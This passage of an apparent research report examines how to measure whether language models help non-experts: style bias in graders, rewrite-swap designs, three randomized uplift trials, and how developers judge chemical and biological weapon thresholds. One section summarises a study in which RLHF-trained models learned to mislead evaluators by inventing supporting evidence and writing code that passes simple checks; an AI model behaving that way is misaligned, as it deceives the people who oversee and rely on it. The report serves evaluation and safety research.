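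If a grader's error rate depends on writing style, one model can score higher than another without being more accurate. Suppose a small and a large model both answer 60% of questions correctly, and the grader wrongly rejects 10% of correct answers from each. If it catches 80% of errors in the small model's plain prose but only 50% in the large model's polished prose, the small model will score 62% and the large one 74%. To check for this bias, the evaluator should insert the same errors into answers written in each model's style and compare how often the grader catches them.

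*Style Wins, Substance Loses* ran a similar test on AI judges of scientific ideas, using ideas from 600 papers and altered versions with added substance, missing substance or flawed logic. On average, four general-purpose judges scored the sounder version higher only 50% of the time. They did so 55% of the time when the weaker version was also persuasively packaged. Telling the judges to allow for style before scoring barely helped.

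Larger judges were not always better. Without background literature, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model scored the sounder version higher in 86% of pairs, compared with 51% for the 27-billion-parameter model. The smaller model also did better in both settings with literature. Ties counted as failures, so the larger model may have done worse only because it gave both versions the same score more often.

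Ties are also why low sensitivity to style doesn't show that a judge is grading correctness. In one setting, a judge called OpenReviewer gave nearly everything the same score, so its scores hardly changed when the style changed, but it also never scored the sounder version higher.

### Carrying out the answer

The strongest test of a procedure is to follow it and measure the result. Suppose a model explains how to make a buffer, a solution that resists changes in pH, from 0.10 M acetic acid and 0.10 M sodium hydroxide. Mixing two volumes of the acid with one of sodium hydroxide leaves equal amounts of acetic acid and acetate, and the pH should be about 4.7. Mixing equal volumes neutralises all the acid and gives a pH of about 8.7. If one answer recommends the first mixture and another the second, a calibrated pH meter can immediately distinguish the results, however well or badly the answers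 are written.

A program can do part of this work without a laboratory. It can extract the volumes and concentrations from the answer and calculate the pH of the mixture, much as RDKit checks a molecule that a model has written. Extraction is the least reliable step, because the program may misread an ambiguous sentence that a person would understand.

When answers are tested in a laboratory, the main risk is that an experienced technician may correct wrong volumes without thinking or supply a missing step. The technician should follow the text literally and record every point where it was unclear. Repeating the procedure helps distinguish a bad answer from a technician's mistake. Carrying out the procedure doesn't test the model's explanation, since a model can recommend the right volumes for the wrong reason. Because of the cost, most evaluators could test only a small sample of answers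 this way, but the results would give them a standard for checking their expert graders.

### Swapping content and wording between siblings

Wording can affect the mark in any method that relies on a reader, and the swap design measures by how much. The evaluator collects answers to the same questions from a small and a large model in the same family, and lists the claims in each answer. A rewriter, usually another language model, then expresses each answer's claims in the other model's wording. A chemist checks that no claim has changed, including numbers, the order of steps and degrees of certainty. Graders mark the two originals and the two rewrites without knowing where each came from, and each grader sees only one version per question.

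In an invented example, the average scores out of 100 are:

| | Small model's wording | Large model's wording |
|---|---|---|
| Small model's content | 50 | 62 |
| Large model's content | 58 | 70 |

The smaller model's original answers score 50 and the larger model's score 70. The larger model's wording adds 12 points, whether the content is the smaller model's (62 − 50) or its own (70 − 58). Its content adds 8 points, whether the wording is the smaller model's (58 − 50) or its own (70 − 62). Wording therefore accounts for 12 points of the 20-point lead and content for 8.

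If the graders had marked correctness alone, the wording effect would have been close to zero. It was 12 points, so they did not, and the planted-error test can show why. The content effect of 8 points is a better estimate of the difference in content, but it still depends on how well the graders detect errors. If s − f is only 0.5 for these graders, the true difference could be 16 points.

In real results, the effects of wording and content may not simply add up. Suppose the large model's content in its own wording scored 76 instead of 70. The large model's wording would then add 12 points to the small model's content but 18 to its own, perhaps because clear prose helps graders see that a subtle point is right. The usual solution is to average each effect, which gives 15 points to wording and 11 to content, and to report that the two effects depend on each other.

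The design also needs a rule for separating content from wording. If the large model explains why phenolphthalein is suitable and the small one only names it, the explanation is an extra claim, so it counts as content. Wording covers tone, grammar, layout and phrasing. A rewriter can't make the small model's answer as long as the large model's without adding claims, so the design can't fully separate the effect of length from that of content.

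The most similar published work, *Content vs. Form* (Kunievsky and Pertusi, 2026), comes from education research and studied why American school students from richer families score higher on persuasive essays than those from poorer families. Kunievsky and Pertusi had a language model rewrite each essay in several ways while keeping its argument. The average score over the rewrites measured content, and the difference between that average and the original's score measured style. They attributed 69% of the 0.67-point gap, on a six-point scale, to content, 26% to style, and 5% to differences in how the two groups' essays were scored.

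Kunievsky and Pertusi predicted the grades for those rewrites with a statistical model trained on human grades for the original essays; no person graded the rewrites themselves. Their percentages also can't be carried over to chemistry, because a good argument is not the same as a correct one. The method can still be used there, but only if the rewriter preserves content, the effects of content and style on the score add together, and each type of rewrite shifts both groups' scores by the same amount.

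They also describe a simpler version that does not need the last two assumptions. A rewriter puts every text into one neutral style, which for siblings might be a plain numbered list. The gap that remains is the content gap in that style, and the rest of the original gap is due to wording. This version takes two rewrites per question, like the full swap, but has the advantage that every answer in the content comparison has passed through the rewriter. The full swap, however, also shows whether wording matters more for one sibling's content than for the other's.

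Translation separates content from form more completely. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, gave AI judges a right and a wrong answer to the same question, one in English and the other in another language. They tested all four combinations of question language and correct-answer language. Most judges favoured the English answer whether or not it was correct.

Rewriting answers can also show that wording isn't the cause of grading errors. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) examined 72 answers by real mathematics students that an AI judge had misgraded by at least two points. When the answers were rewritten in a standard format that kept each student's reasoning, the judge still misgraded 88.9% of them by at least that much, apparently because it had trouble following how students think.

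### Rewriters that repair or add errors

A capable rewriter may correct a mistake without mentioning it. If it changes "methyl orange" to "phenolphthalein" while polishing the small model's answer, the higher mark will look like an effect of wording. If 3 of the 12 points that the small model's content gained in the example came from such corrections, wording would have added only 9.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the problem in *RATE* using reward models, which score text as a stand-in for human preferences. They added typing errors to film reviews that began with a vowel, then told GPT-4o to change only whether a review began with a vowel. GPT-4o also fixed the typing errors. In one case, the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which made it look as if the reward model penalised opening vowels.

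They solved this by rewriting the text a second time, back to an opening vowel, and comparing the two rewrites. Neither rewrite had typing errors, and the second again scored −5.6, so the false effect disappeared. In a swap, the evaluator can do the same by putting each original answer into its sibling's wording and back, so that all four versions have passed through the rewriter.

Using the same rewriter on both siblings' answers cancels out changes that affect both equally, but factual repairs help the small model more because it has more errors to repair. Suppose 50% of the small model's answers and 30% of the large model's are wrong, and the rewriter fixes a fifth of the wrong answers from each. The error rates fall to 40% and 24%, and the gap in accuracy shrinks from 20 points to 16.

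Rewriters introduce errors too, sometimes by changing one small word. In *Say It Another Way* (2025), a model asked to vary prepositions turned a "family with young kids" into a "family alongside young kids". In chemistry, diluting 10 mL of vinegar *to* 100 mL makes it ten times weaker, but diluting it *with* 100 mL of water makes it eleven times weaker. A rewriter that confuses the two introduces an error of about 9%.

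Some published rewrites meant to change an answer's style also add content. *VoirDire* (2026) notes that a widely available set of GPT-4 rewrites, meant to add rich formatting or references, can also rephrase or expand the answers. Each added reference is a new claim that may be false.

In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, two people compared 240 style-only rewrites with their originals and found that 92.5% preserved the scientific content. The figure was 97.5% for simple paraphrases and 87.5% for the most promotional style. If 7.5% of rewrites change the content, the resulting error could be as large as the 8-point effect in the example, so a chemist should compare every pair rather than a sample.

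Evaluators can take several precautions against the rewriter correcting mistakes in the answers. Feuer and colleagues told their rewriter, "Do not correct factual errors you encounter." An evaluator can also replace numbers and compound names with neutral labels before the rewrite and restore them afterwards, so that the rewriter has less to correct, or plant known mistakes in some answers and count how many remain after the rewrite.

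### A protocol for a whole family

An evaluator can combine these methods to compare all the models in a family:

1. Write the questions, reference answers and rubrics before running any model. Include questions with checkable answers and questions that ask for explanations or procedures, at several levels of difficulty. Set the weights and decide which errors are fatal at this stage too.

2. Test every grader, human or AI, on planted errors in each sibling's wording. Replace graders who miss many errors, reject many correct answers, or catch fewer errors in one sibling's prose than in another's.

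3. Give every sibling the same questions, prompts, tools and allowance for reasoning. Repeat the test with a larger allowance, because the ranking may change. Record answers that ran out of room separately from wrong ones.

4. Run the questions once with an instruction to guess when unsure and once with a stated penalty for wrong answers. Count correct answers, partly correct answers, errors and abstentions separately each time.

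5. Let a program mark the checkable answers. For the others, have blinded specialists mark each claim and apply the rubric, with at least two of them marking a shared sample so that their agreement can be calculated.

6. Ask different people to rate fluency, and tell them to ignore whether the answer is true. Keep this score apart from the accuracy score.

7. Put a random sample of free-text answers through the swap, starting with the smallest and largest siblings. Carry out a few safe procedures in software or a laboratory and compare the outcomes with the specialists' marks.

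8. Compare siblings question by question. Publish the result for each question, and report the differences in checkable accuracy, free-text content, wording, fluency and abstention separately, each with its margin of error.

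## Trials in which non-experts use the models

Correct instructions for titrating vinegar help a beginner only if the beginner asks for them, trusts them and can carry them out. Grading the instructions doesn't test any of this, so researchers have to give the model to people and count how many succeed to learn how much it helps.

### How a trial measures uplift

A trial assigns people at random to groups. One group uses the model, usually alongside the internet, and another uses only the tools they would otherwise have. Without random assignment, a gap between the groups might arise only because keener or better-educated people choose to use models. The outcome should be something that the quality of the writing can't affect, such as a reading on a pH meter, and whoever measures it should not know which group the work came from.

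A third arm, in which the model does the task alone, shows how much of the model's ability reaches its users. A full comparison of two siblings therefore takes five groups: people with ordinary tools, people with each sibling, and each sibling alone. Suppose that 40% of beginners succeed with ordinary tools, 50% with the small model and 55% with the large one, and that the two models score 60% and 80% alone. The uplift is 10 percentage points for the small model and 15 for the large one. The share of the larger model's extra accuracy that reaches its users is

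(55 − 50) / (80 − 60) = 0.25

so a 20-point lead on the test is worth only 5 points to the people who use it.

Three trials published in February 2026 each had some of these arms, though none compared siblings. Their results look contradictory at first.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five biology tasks: handling small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA.

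All participants could use the internet. The 77 people in the model arm could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the safety classifiers that normally block some requests. The staff who tested the samples did not know which arm each sample came from.

The main outcome was completing the three central tasks (cells, DNA and virus). Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). So few people succeeded in either arm that this difference is almost no evidence about whether the models helped.

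On the individual tasks, people with models had higher success rates on four of the five, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without (P = 0.059), and the model arm succeeded about six days earlier. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. However, excluding people who dropped out weakens the benefit of random assignment, because those who stayed in each arm may no longer be alike.

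Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that people with language models would be 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind as people without them, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. A value of 1 would mean no effect, and they put the probability that the true value is above 1 at 85.5%. They chose this analysis after low completion rates had left their planned one with little statistical power, so the estimate of 1.42 should be treated as a best guess.

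Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the model arm and 12% of the internet arm would complete the central tasks. Because the actual rates were much lower, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the internet arm's 6.6% to about 12%. If models raised the rate for the whole sequence by a factor of 1.4, from 6.6% to 9.2%, detecting the increase would take roughly 1,600 people per arm, according to the sample-size formula for comparing two test scores. The trial therefore provides good evidence against a very large effect but little evidence for or against a modest one.

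The two arms differed more in partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the model arm than of the control arm completed each of 21 steps. The models seem to have helped people start the tasks and get further through them, but few more people finished within eight weeks.

The participants' conversations suggest one reason is that models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often gave wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials in the DNA task. An answer that sounds complete can prompt a beginner to act even if it is wrong. People with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than the others, but asked for the correct ones about as often.

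Part of the difficulty also lay in the physical work. Participants in both arms rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because sterile technique and the look of healthy cells are easier to show than to describe. Over the eight weeks, participants who had models came to find them less helpful, while those who didn't increasingly believed models would have helped.

### Written and coding problems in biology

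In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect on in silico work, meaning work done at a computer. Novices answered questions from eight sets of difficult problems, with up to 13 hours for some. After adjusting for differences between people and questions, the researchers estimated that accuracy rose from about 5% with the internet only to over 17% with models.

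The headline result is that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). A success rate of 5% corresponds to odds of 0.053, and multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives 0.22, or a success rate of about 18%. The success rate therefore rose by a factor of about three and a half. This is a large gain, but the novices with models still got most of the questions wrong.

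The low starting point is partly due to the question format. On several of the tests, participants had to pick all the true statements, and no false ones, from a list of four to ten. With five statements, a random choice succeeds about 3% of the time. On one such test, the Virology Capabilities Test, people with only the internet scored 5.1%, which is not far above guessing, and people with models scored 27.7%.

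Novices with models also outscored experts on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the experts scored 22.2%. They worked without models and had 15 to 30 minutes per question, whereas the novices had up to an hour and a half. The comparison shows that the questions were hard for experts with limited time, but it does not show that a novice with a model can replace an expert.

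This trial did report scores for models working alone, which were usually higher than those of the novices who used them. On a test of molecular biology, models alone scored 49.2% and novices with models 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, a public test of practical research skills, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%. Refusals are unlikely to explain much of the gap, since 89.6% of the participants with models gave no sign that safeguards had caused them difficulty. More probably, participants overruled correct answers or didn't know which answer to trust when models disagreed. About half of them expressed uncertainty when comparing models' answers, and participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

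The exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of very difficult questions, on which novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. This is weak evidence that the novices added anything to the model's performance, because the trial used only 18 questions from the test and some participants had found questions from it posted in full online.

The sample was small for such a broad claim. Ten people without scientific degrees or careers answered most of the written questions, alternating in a fixed order between working with and without models. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one coding task each. Some participants had experience testing language models, so they may have used the models better than most novices would.

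### Medical decisions by the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial with the most participants and the clearest comparison with models working alone. The participants, 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom, read short descriptions of everyday medical problems. They had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five responses, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. A panel of doctors had agreed on the best response to each case, and a separate panel had listed the relevant conditions.

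Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a Cohere model that searches the web before answering) or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted health website. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

When Bean and colleagues gave the full descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the best response in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the best response in fewer than 44.2%. They chose the best response no more often than the control arm, and the uplift in naming a relevant condition was negative. The control arm had 1.76 times their odds of naming one, which puts its rate somewhere below 48%.

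On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% when tested without users. Users often left out important symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, and users supplied more of it later in only seven of those. The models also misunderstood some messages. Two users described symptoms of a dangerous kind of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

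Users also dropped relevant conditions when choosing which suggestions to believe. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions users finally listed, 38.7% were relevant, only slightly more than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. Users named a relevant condition about half as often as the models had mentioned one.

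The scoring rule probably makes the gap look somewhat larger than it is. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, with no penalty for wrong ones. Users listed only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that replied with a long list had a better chance of including a match. The rule can't explain why the control arm did better than people with models, since it applied to both groups.

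Ordinary tests did not predict these failures. Bean and colleagues scored the models on medical licensing exam questions that matched the conditions in each case. Users sometimes succeeded less than 20% of the time on cases where the model scored above 80%. The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model playing a patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants, and did poorly on different cases.

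### Why the results differ

The three trials asked people to do very different things with what the models told them:

| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Bean and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 novices | 57 novices | 1,298 members of the public |
| Task | Laboratory work over eight weeks | Written and coding problems | Judging everyday medical cases |
| Outcome | Finishing three linked tasks | Correct answers | Naming a relevant condition |
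| Models | Mid-2025 | 2025 | 2024 |
| Success with ordinary tools | 6.6% | About 5% | Below 48% |
| Success with models | 5.2% | Over 17% | Below 34.5% |
| Models alone | Not tested | Usually better than novices with models | 94.9% |

How much a person has to do between the model's answer and the final outcome explains much of the pattern. In the written biology problems, a participant could give the model the whole question and submit its reply. Bean and colleagues' participants had to decide which details to give the model, then choose among its suggestions. The laboratory participants had to do both and then carry out the work by hand, where one mistake could ruin days of effort.

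The trials' different outcome measures add to the difference in their results. To succeed in Hong and colleagues' trial, participants had to finish three linked tasks, and most failed at some point whether or not they had a model. If Zhang and colleagues had given credit only to people who got three linked problems right, their success rates would also have been much lower. The laboratory results for individual steps look more like the gains on written problems.

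Models also have less to add on tasks where ordinary tools already work well. A health website covers common symptoms, but the hardest biology questions don't have an obvious page to look up. One of Zhang and colleagues' eight task sets fits this explanation. It was the only one for which participants received the most important scientific paper in advance, and the only one on which models did not help. The internet-only group scored 58.2% and the group with models scored 53.4%. This result is only suggestive, because Zhang and colleagues accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task and the models sometimes refused to help with it.

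People in both the laboratory and computer-based trials used OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so the age of the models can't explain why the trials disagree. The models' age may help explain why people gained more on written problems in 2025 than they had before. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, describes two earlier studies of written work related to biological threats. OpenAI's study, with 100 participants, found that GPT-4 gave at most a mild and statistically insignificant gain over the internet. A study by the research organisation RAND found no significant difference in the quality of plans.

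Newer models might also have done better in the medical trial, but they would have had to be better at asking for missing information and at showing which suggestion matters most. Knowing more about the conditions would have made little difference, because the 2024 models already named a relevant one almost every time they had the full description. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), a trial that ran from November 2025 to May 2026, tests something close to these conversational skills. It compares model-based assistants that guide patients through preparing for a medical appointment with a chatbot that has minimal instructions. All three arms used a language model, so the trial can show whether the design of the conversation matters but not whether language models help patients more than ordinary tools do.

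No published laboratory trial with novices appears to have used models released in 2026. The September review still relies on Hong and colleagues' trial for its evidence on novices doing laboratory work, and describes that evidence as mixed. The figure of 1.4 applies to models from mid-2025. Today's models are considerably more capable, so it may be too low for them.

### Whether people notice errors

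Zhou and colleagues' survey found that non-experts often accepted wrong answers to science questions. Later experiments tested what makes people believe an answer.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people judged how likely a model's answer was to be correct. They saw the answer and an explanation but not the model's internal confidence, which the researchers measured from the probabilities the model gave to different answers. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.

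Steyvers and colleagues used a statistic called AUC to measure how well people could tell the models' right answers from their wrong ones. AUC is the chance that a person has more confidence in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect discrimination. People scored about 0.59 to 0.60 after reading the models' ordinary explanations, whereas the models' internal confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78. That confidence therefore contained information about likely mistakes that was missing from the explanations.

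In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, while the shortest replies gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at telling which were right (AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest replies). A larger model that writes longer explanations could therefore gain readers' trust without helping them tell whether its answers are right.

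People trusted an answer less when its explanation began "I am not sure". When the researchers selected explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, probably because most of them lacked the knowledge to find a better one. A warning that the model is unsure is more useful to someone who can consult a handbook.

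Training can make wrong answers more convincing even when a model's size stays the same. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is an early demonstration. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a form of post-training that rewards a model for answers people are likely to approve of. Wen and colleagues applied it to two 7-billion-parameter models, one for answering questions about long passages and one for programming. They then gave people three minutes to judge each answer about a passage and ten minutes to judge each program.

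After the training, the share of answers that the evaluators approved rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, depending on the task and reward, but the share of correct answers barely rose. In one version of the question-answering task, they accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before the training and 65.1% afterwards. Each question about a passage had only two possible answers, and evaluators in that version were wrong 58.5% of the time after the training, more often than if they had guessed at random. In programming, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 18.3 points. The question-answering model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and the programming model wrote code that passed simple checks but failed harder ones.

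These results come from old, small models and from evaluators under time pressure. The evaluators were not typical beginners either: the programming group were students of computer science or electronic engineering. But the size of the change shows how much extra accuracy it could take to compensate for more convincing errors. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, its users accept every correct answer and 41% of the wrong ones, and they find the right answer elsewhere whenever they reject a wrong one. They finish with

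60% + 40% × 0.59 ≈ 84%

correct. If they accept 65% of wrong answers instead, they finish with only 74%. The model's own accuracy would have to rise from 60% to about 75% to bring them back to 84%. This simple calculation flatters the users, who in reality would also reject some correct answers and fail to find replacements for some wrong ones.

Novices in Zhang and colleagues' trial were also overconfident, though slightly less so with models. When they said they were completely certain, those with models were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for those without. Novices with models also seem to have passed on some of the models' style along with the content, since their answers were about 38 words longer, more likely to contain step-by-step lists and slightly less clear than those of novices without models.

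Professional training doesn't remove the problem entirely. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) recruited 46 doctors who assessed skin conditions in their work and had each answer 16 questions with a model's help. The researchers did not warn them that the model was wrong on some questions. As the paper's title reports, the model made the doctors more accurate overall but also led them to rely on it when they shouldn't have.

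### Evidence on model size

No published randomised trial seems to have given non-experts smaller and larger models from the same family and measured whether these participants succeeded at a task. The closest experiments compare models from a wider range, and they study professionals or measure a different outcome.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) reports a trial in which 300 professional translators completed 1,800 tasks, using one of 13 models or working in a control group. Each tenfold increase in the computing used to train the model made them 12.3% faster and raised their grades by 0.18 standard deviations, enough to move a translator from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. Lower-skilled translators gained four times as much as higher-skilled ones. Less trained people might therefore benefit more from a better model. However, even the weaker translators could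 read both languages and correct a bad sentence, whereas a chemistry novice has no comparable way to check a procedure.

A second experiment, Merali's *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), used 13 models and more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Each year of model progress reduced the time per task by 8%, and Merali attributes 56% of the gains to more compute and 44% to better methods. Gains were smaller on tasks that required the model to use tools over several steps. Training compute grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of text, so neither experiment isolates the effect of model size.

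The largest experiment on model size measured persuasion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, used 24 models of very different sizes to write 720 messages about American political issues, and tested them on 25,982 people. Larger models were more persuasive, but the gains shrank so quickly that the best models of the time barely beat models a tenth of their size. The larger models' advantage appeared to come entirely from writing coherently and staying on topic. These were single messages about politics, and a longer exchange about chemistry may work differently. Still, the finding suggests that a fairly small model can write persuasively enough to mislead people, so the larger model in a family may not add much to that risk.

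The medical trial offers a hint about whether a model that is more accurate alone also helps its users more. Its three models came from different developers, and they ranked differently when tested alone than in conversation with users. Alone, Llama 3 named a relevant condition most often (99.2%) and Command R+ least often (90.8%). In conversation, Command R+ mentioned one most often (73.2%, against 67.0% for Llama 3 and 65.7% for GPT-4o), yet its users listed the fewest relevant conditions in their final answers. Many of these differences are within the margin of error, but there is no sign in them that the model that scores best alone gives its users the best results.

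In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, participants were nearly as accurate as the model they used. On the multiple-choice questions, participants using GPT-3.5 were right 51% of the time, compared with 52% for the model alone. Those using PaLM 2 were right 45% of the time, compared with 47% for the model. Participants saw the model's choice and agreed with it in 82% of cases. When they overruled it, they were right less often than the model had been. If a larger model in the same family gave more correct answers in this format, its users probably would too, even if they understood none of the explanations.

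If a larger model in a family mentioned a relevant condition in 79% of medical conversations, compared with 69% for a smaller one, and users still took up about half of these suggestions, their success rate would rise from about 34% to 39%. A trial would need about 1,450 people per arm to detect that difference, more than twice the number of responses that Bean and colleagues collected for each model. A laboratory trial of the same size would cost far more, which may be why nobody seems to have run one comparing models from the same family.

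## How developers and institutes infer uplift from tests of the model

A developer has to choose safeguards before it releases a model, which usually leaves no time for a trial with non-experts. Hong and colleagues published their laboratory results more than six months after their participants started, and by then the developers had released newer models. Developers therefore base decisions about dangerous uses mostly on tests of the model alone, plus short exercises with a few experts. They describe both in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Chemical and biological weapons get particular attention because lack of expertise is one of the main barriers to making them.

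### From a test score to uplift

Inferring uplift from a test score requires several assumptions. The score has to reflect correct content and not just good prose. The model has to do as well with a non-expert's vague or incomplete questions as it did on the test. The non-expert must then choose the right advice, notice mistakes and carry out the work by hand. The outcome also has to be better than the same person would achieve with a search engine and textbooks.

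How well these assumptions hold depends on the task. The models' accuracy carried over to users much less in the medical trial than in the trial with written biology problems.

A low score is easier to interpret than a high one. A model that can't answer questions about a technique is unlikely to teach it to anyone, though a low score can also come from refusals. Anthropic's June 2026 system card covers Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. To keep refusals from lowering the scores, Anthropic ran many of the tests on an earlier "helpful-only" version without the safety training.

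### What the thresholds require

The June card describes two thresholds from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known chemical or biological weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of these kinds. CB-1 is closer to this report's question about non-experts.

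Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, although it finds it hard to be fully confident that any model does. It judged the model to be below CB-2, though less clearly so than earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, gives the same two verdicts. The company's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for new weapons among the policy changes since the previous risk report. If that change came after the June card, the two CB-2 verdicts rest on different definitions.

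OpenAI draws similar lines in the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. A model has "High" capability in biology and chemistry if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat, and "Critical" capability if it could help an expert develop a dangerous new one. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High as a precaution, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice that much.

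### What each test rewards

The Virology Capabilities Test covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), virology experts wrote and reviewed the test's 279 questions, 172 of which need images, and left out explicitly hazardous material. The test measures practical knowledge but doesn't measure whether anyone could complete a harmful project.

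The test measures correctness without rewarding polish, because a model only selects options. Mythos 5 scored 56%, compared with 22.1% for experts. On the questions without images, *Beam Model Technical Report* gives an expert score of 21.1%. As with the novices' scores on the same test, a lead over experts who had limited time doesn't show that a model could replace a virologist.

Anthropic's long-form virology tasks are harder to interpret. The model plans a complex process, and each part of the plan is scored against a rubric. On one task, Mythos 5 scored 0.77 out of 1, compared with 0.82 for the earlier Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 wrote shorter answers and often skipped small steps that earn marks, and concluded that the model was no less capable. That may be true for an expert reader, who can supply the missing steps. A non-expert may need them, so the longer answer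 could provide more uplift in this case.

Other tests compare the model's output with laboratory measurements. In one, Mythos 5 predicted the measured properties of RNA sequences and scored above the 90th percentile of 57 human participants. The score doesn't depend on how well the model writes. The test is relevant to CB-2 because it concerns the design of new biological sequences, but it provides little evidence about how much the model helps beginners.

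Expert ratings provide much of the remaining evidence:

| Kind of test | Basis of the score | Result for Mythos 5 | Separates correctness from polish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Selected options | 56%, against 22.1% for experts | Yes |
| Long-form virology tasks | Rubric | 0.77 and 0.91 | Partly, since more detail earns more marks |
| RNA prediction | Laboratory measurements | Above the 90th percentile of participants | Yes |
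| Expert red-teaming | Experts' ratings of uplift and feasibility | Near specialist level in a few areas of chemistry | No |
| Chemistry uplift trial | External experts, using a rubric | Moderate uplift | No |
| Crop protection exercise | Independent experts' grades | Generalists often beat specialists | No |

In red-teaming, experts probe a model for dangerous abilities and weaknesses. They could give a plan a high overall rating because it reads well, so their written comments are more useful for telling accuracy from fluency. The chemistry experts reported that the model made arithmetic mistakes, could not produce or check correct molecular notation, and gave different estimates of the same quantity when asked again. It also gave figures with equal confidence whether it had found, estimated or invented them, and the experts could tell which only by recalculating them.

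The chemistry trial comes closer to measuring uplift because it had a control group. Seven chemists used the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift and concludes that even non-experts benefit. However, all ten participants had PhDs in chemistry. They may not have been experts in this task, but they could check a calculation, which someone with only a basic technical background often can't do. Ten people are also too few to estimate the gain precisely.

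In the crop exercise, six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, designed ways to protect plants from a hypothetical disease. Three specialised in plant disease and three were generalists. Two of the three generalist teams outscored all three specialist teams. If both kinds of team were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the generalists would occur by chance one time in five. The result suggests that the specialists' advantage had become small, but six teams are too few to establish that it had disappeared. The exercise also didn't measure how much the model improved the plans, because every team had the model, and it didn't test whether the plans would work, because nobody carried them out.

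Government institutes test some models independently. The US AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) each tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Their joint evaluation covered biological capabilities and the effectiveness of safeguards, among other subjects. For the safeguard tests, the US institute used an automated grader, which could have some of the stylistic biases of other AI judges.

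### How convincing errors can cancel an accuracy gain

Anthropic also says that Mythos 5 overlooks how errors compound over a long project. Anyone who infers uplift from scores on single questions has the same problem.

Suppose that a beginner follows a model's instructions for a harmless ten-step procedure, such as measuring the acid in vinegar. Each step is right with probability p. If a step is wrong, the beginner catches and fixes it with probability d. The chance that all ten steps end up right is

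[1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)]¹⁰

A small model might have p = 0.80 and write clumsily enough that users catch half its errors. Its larger sibling might have p = 0.88 but make errors so plausible that users catch only a fifth:

| | p | d | Chance that a step ends up right | Chance that all ten do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.80 | 0.5 | 90.0% | 35% |
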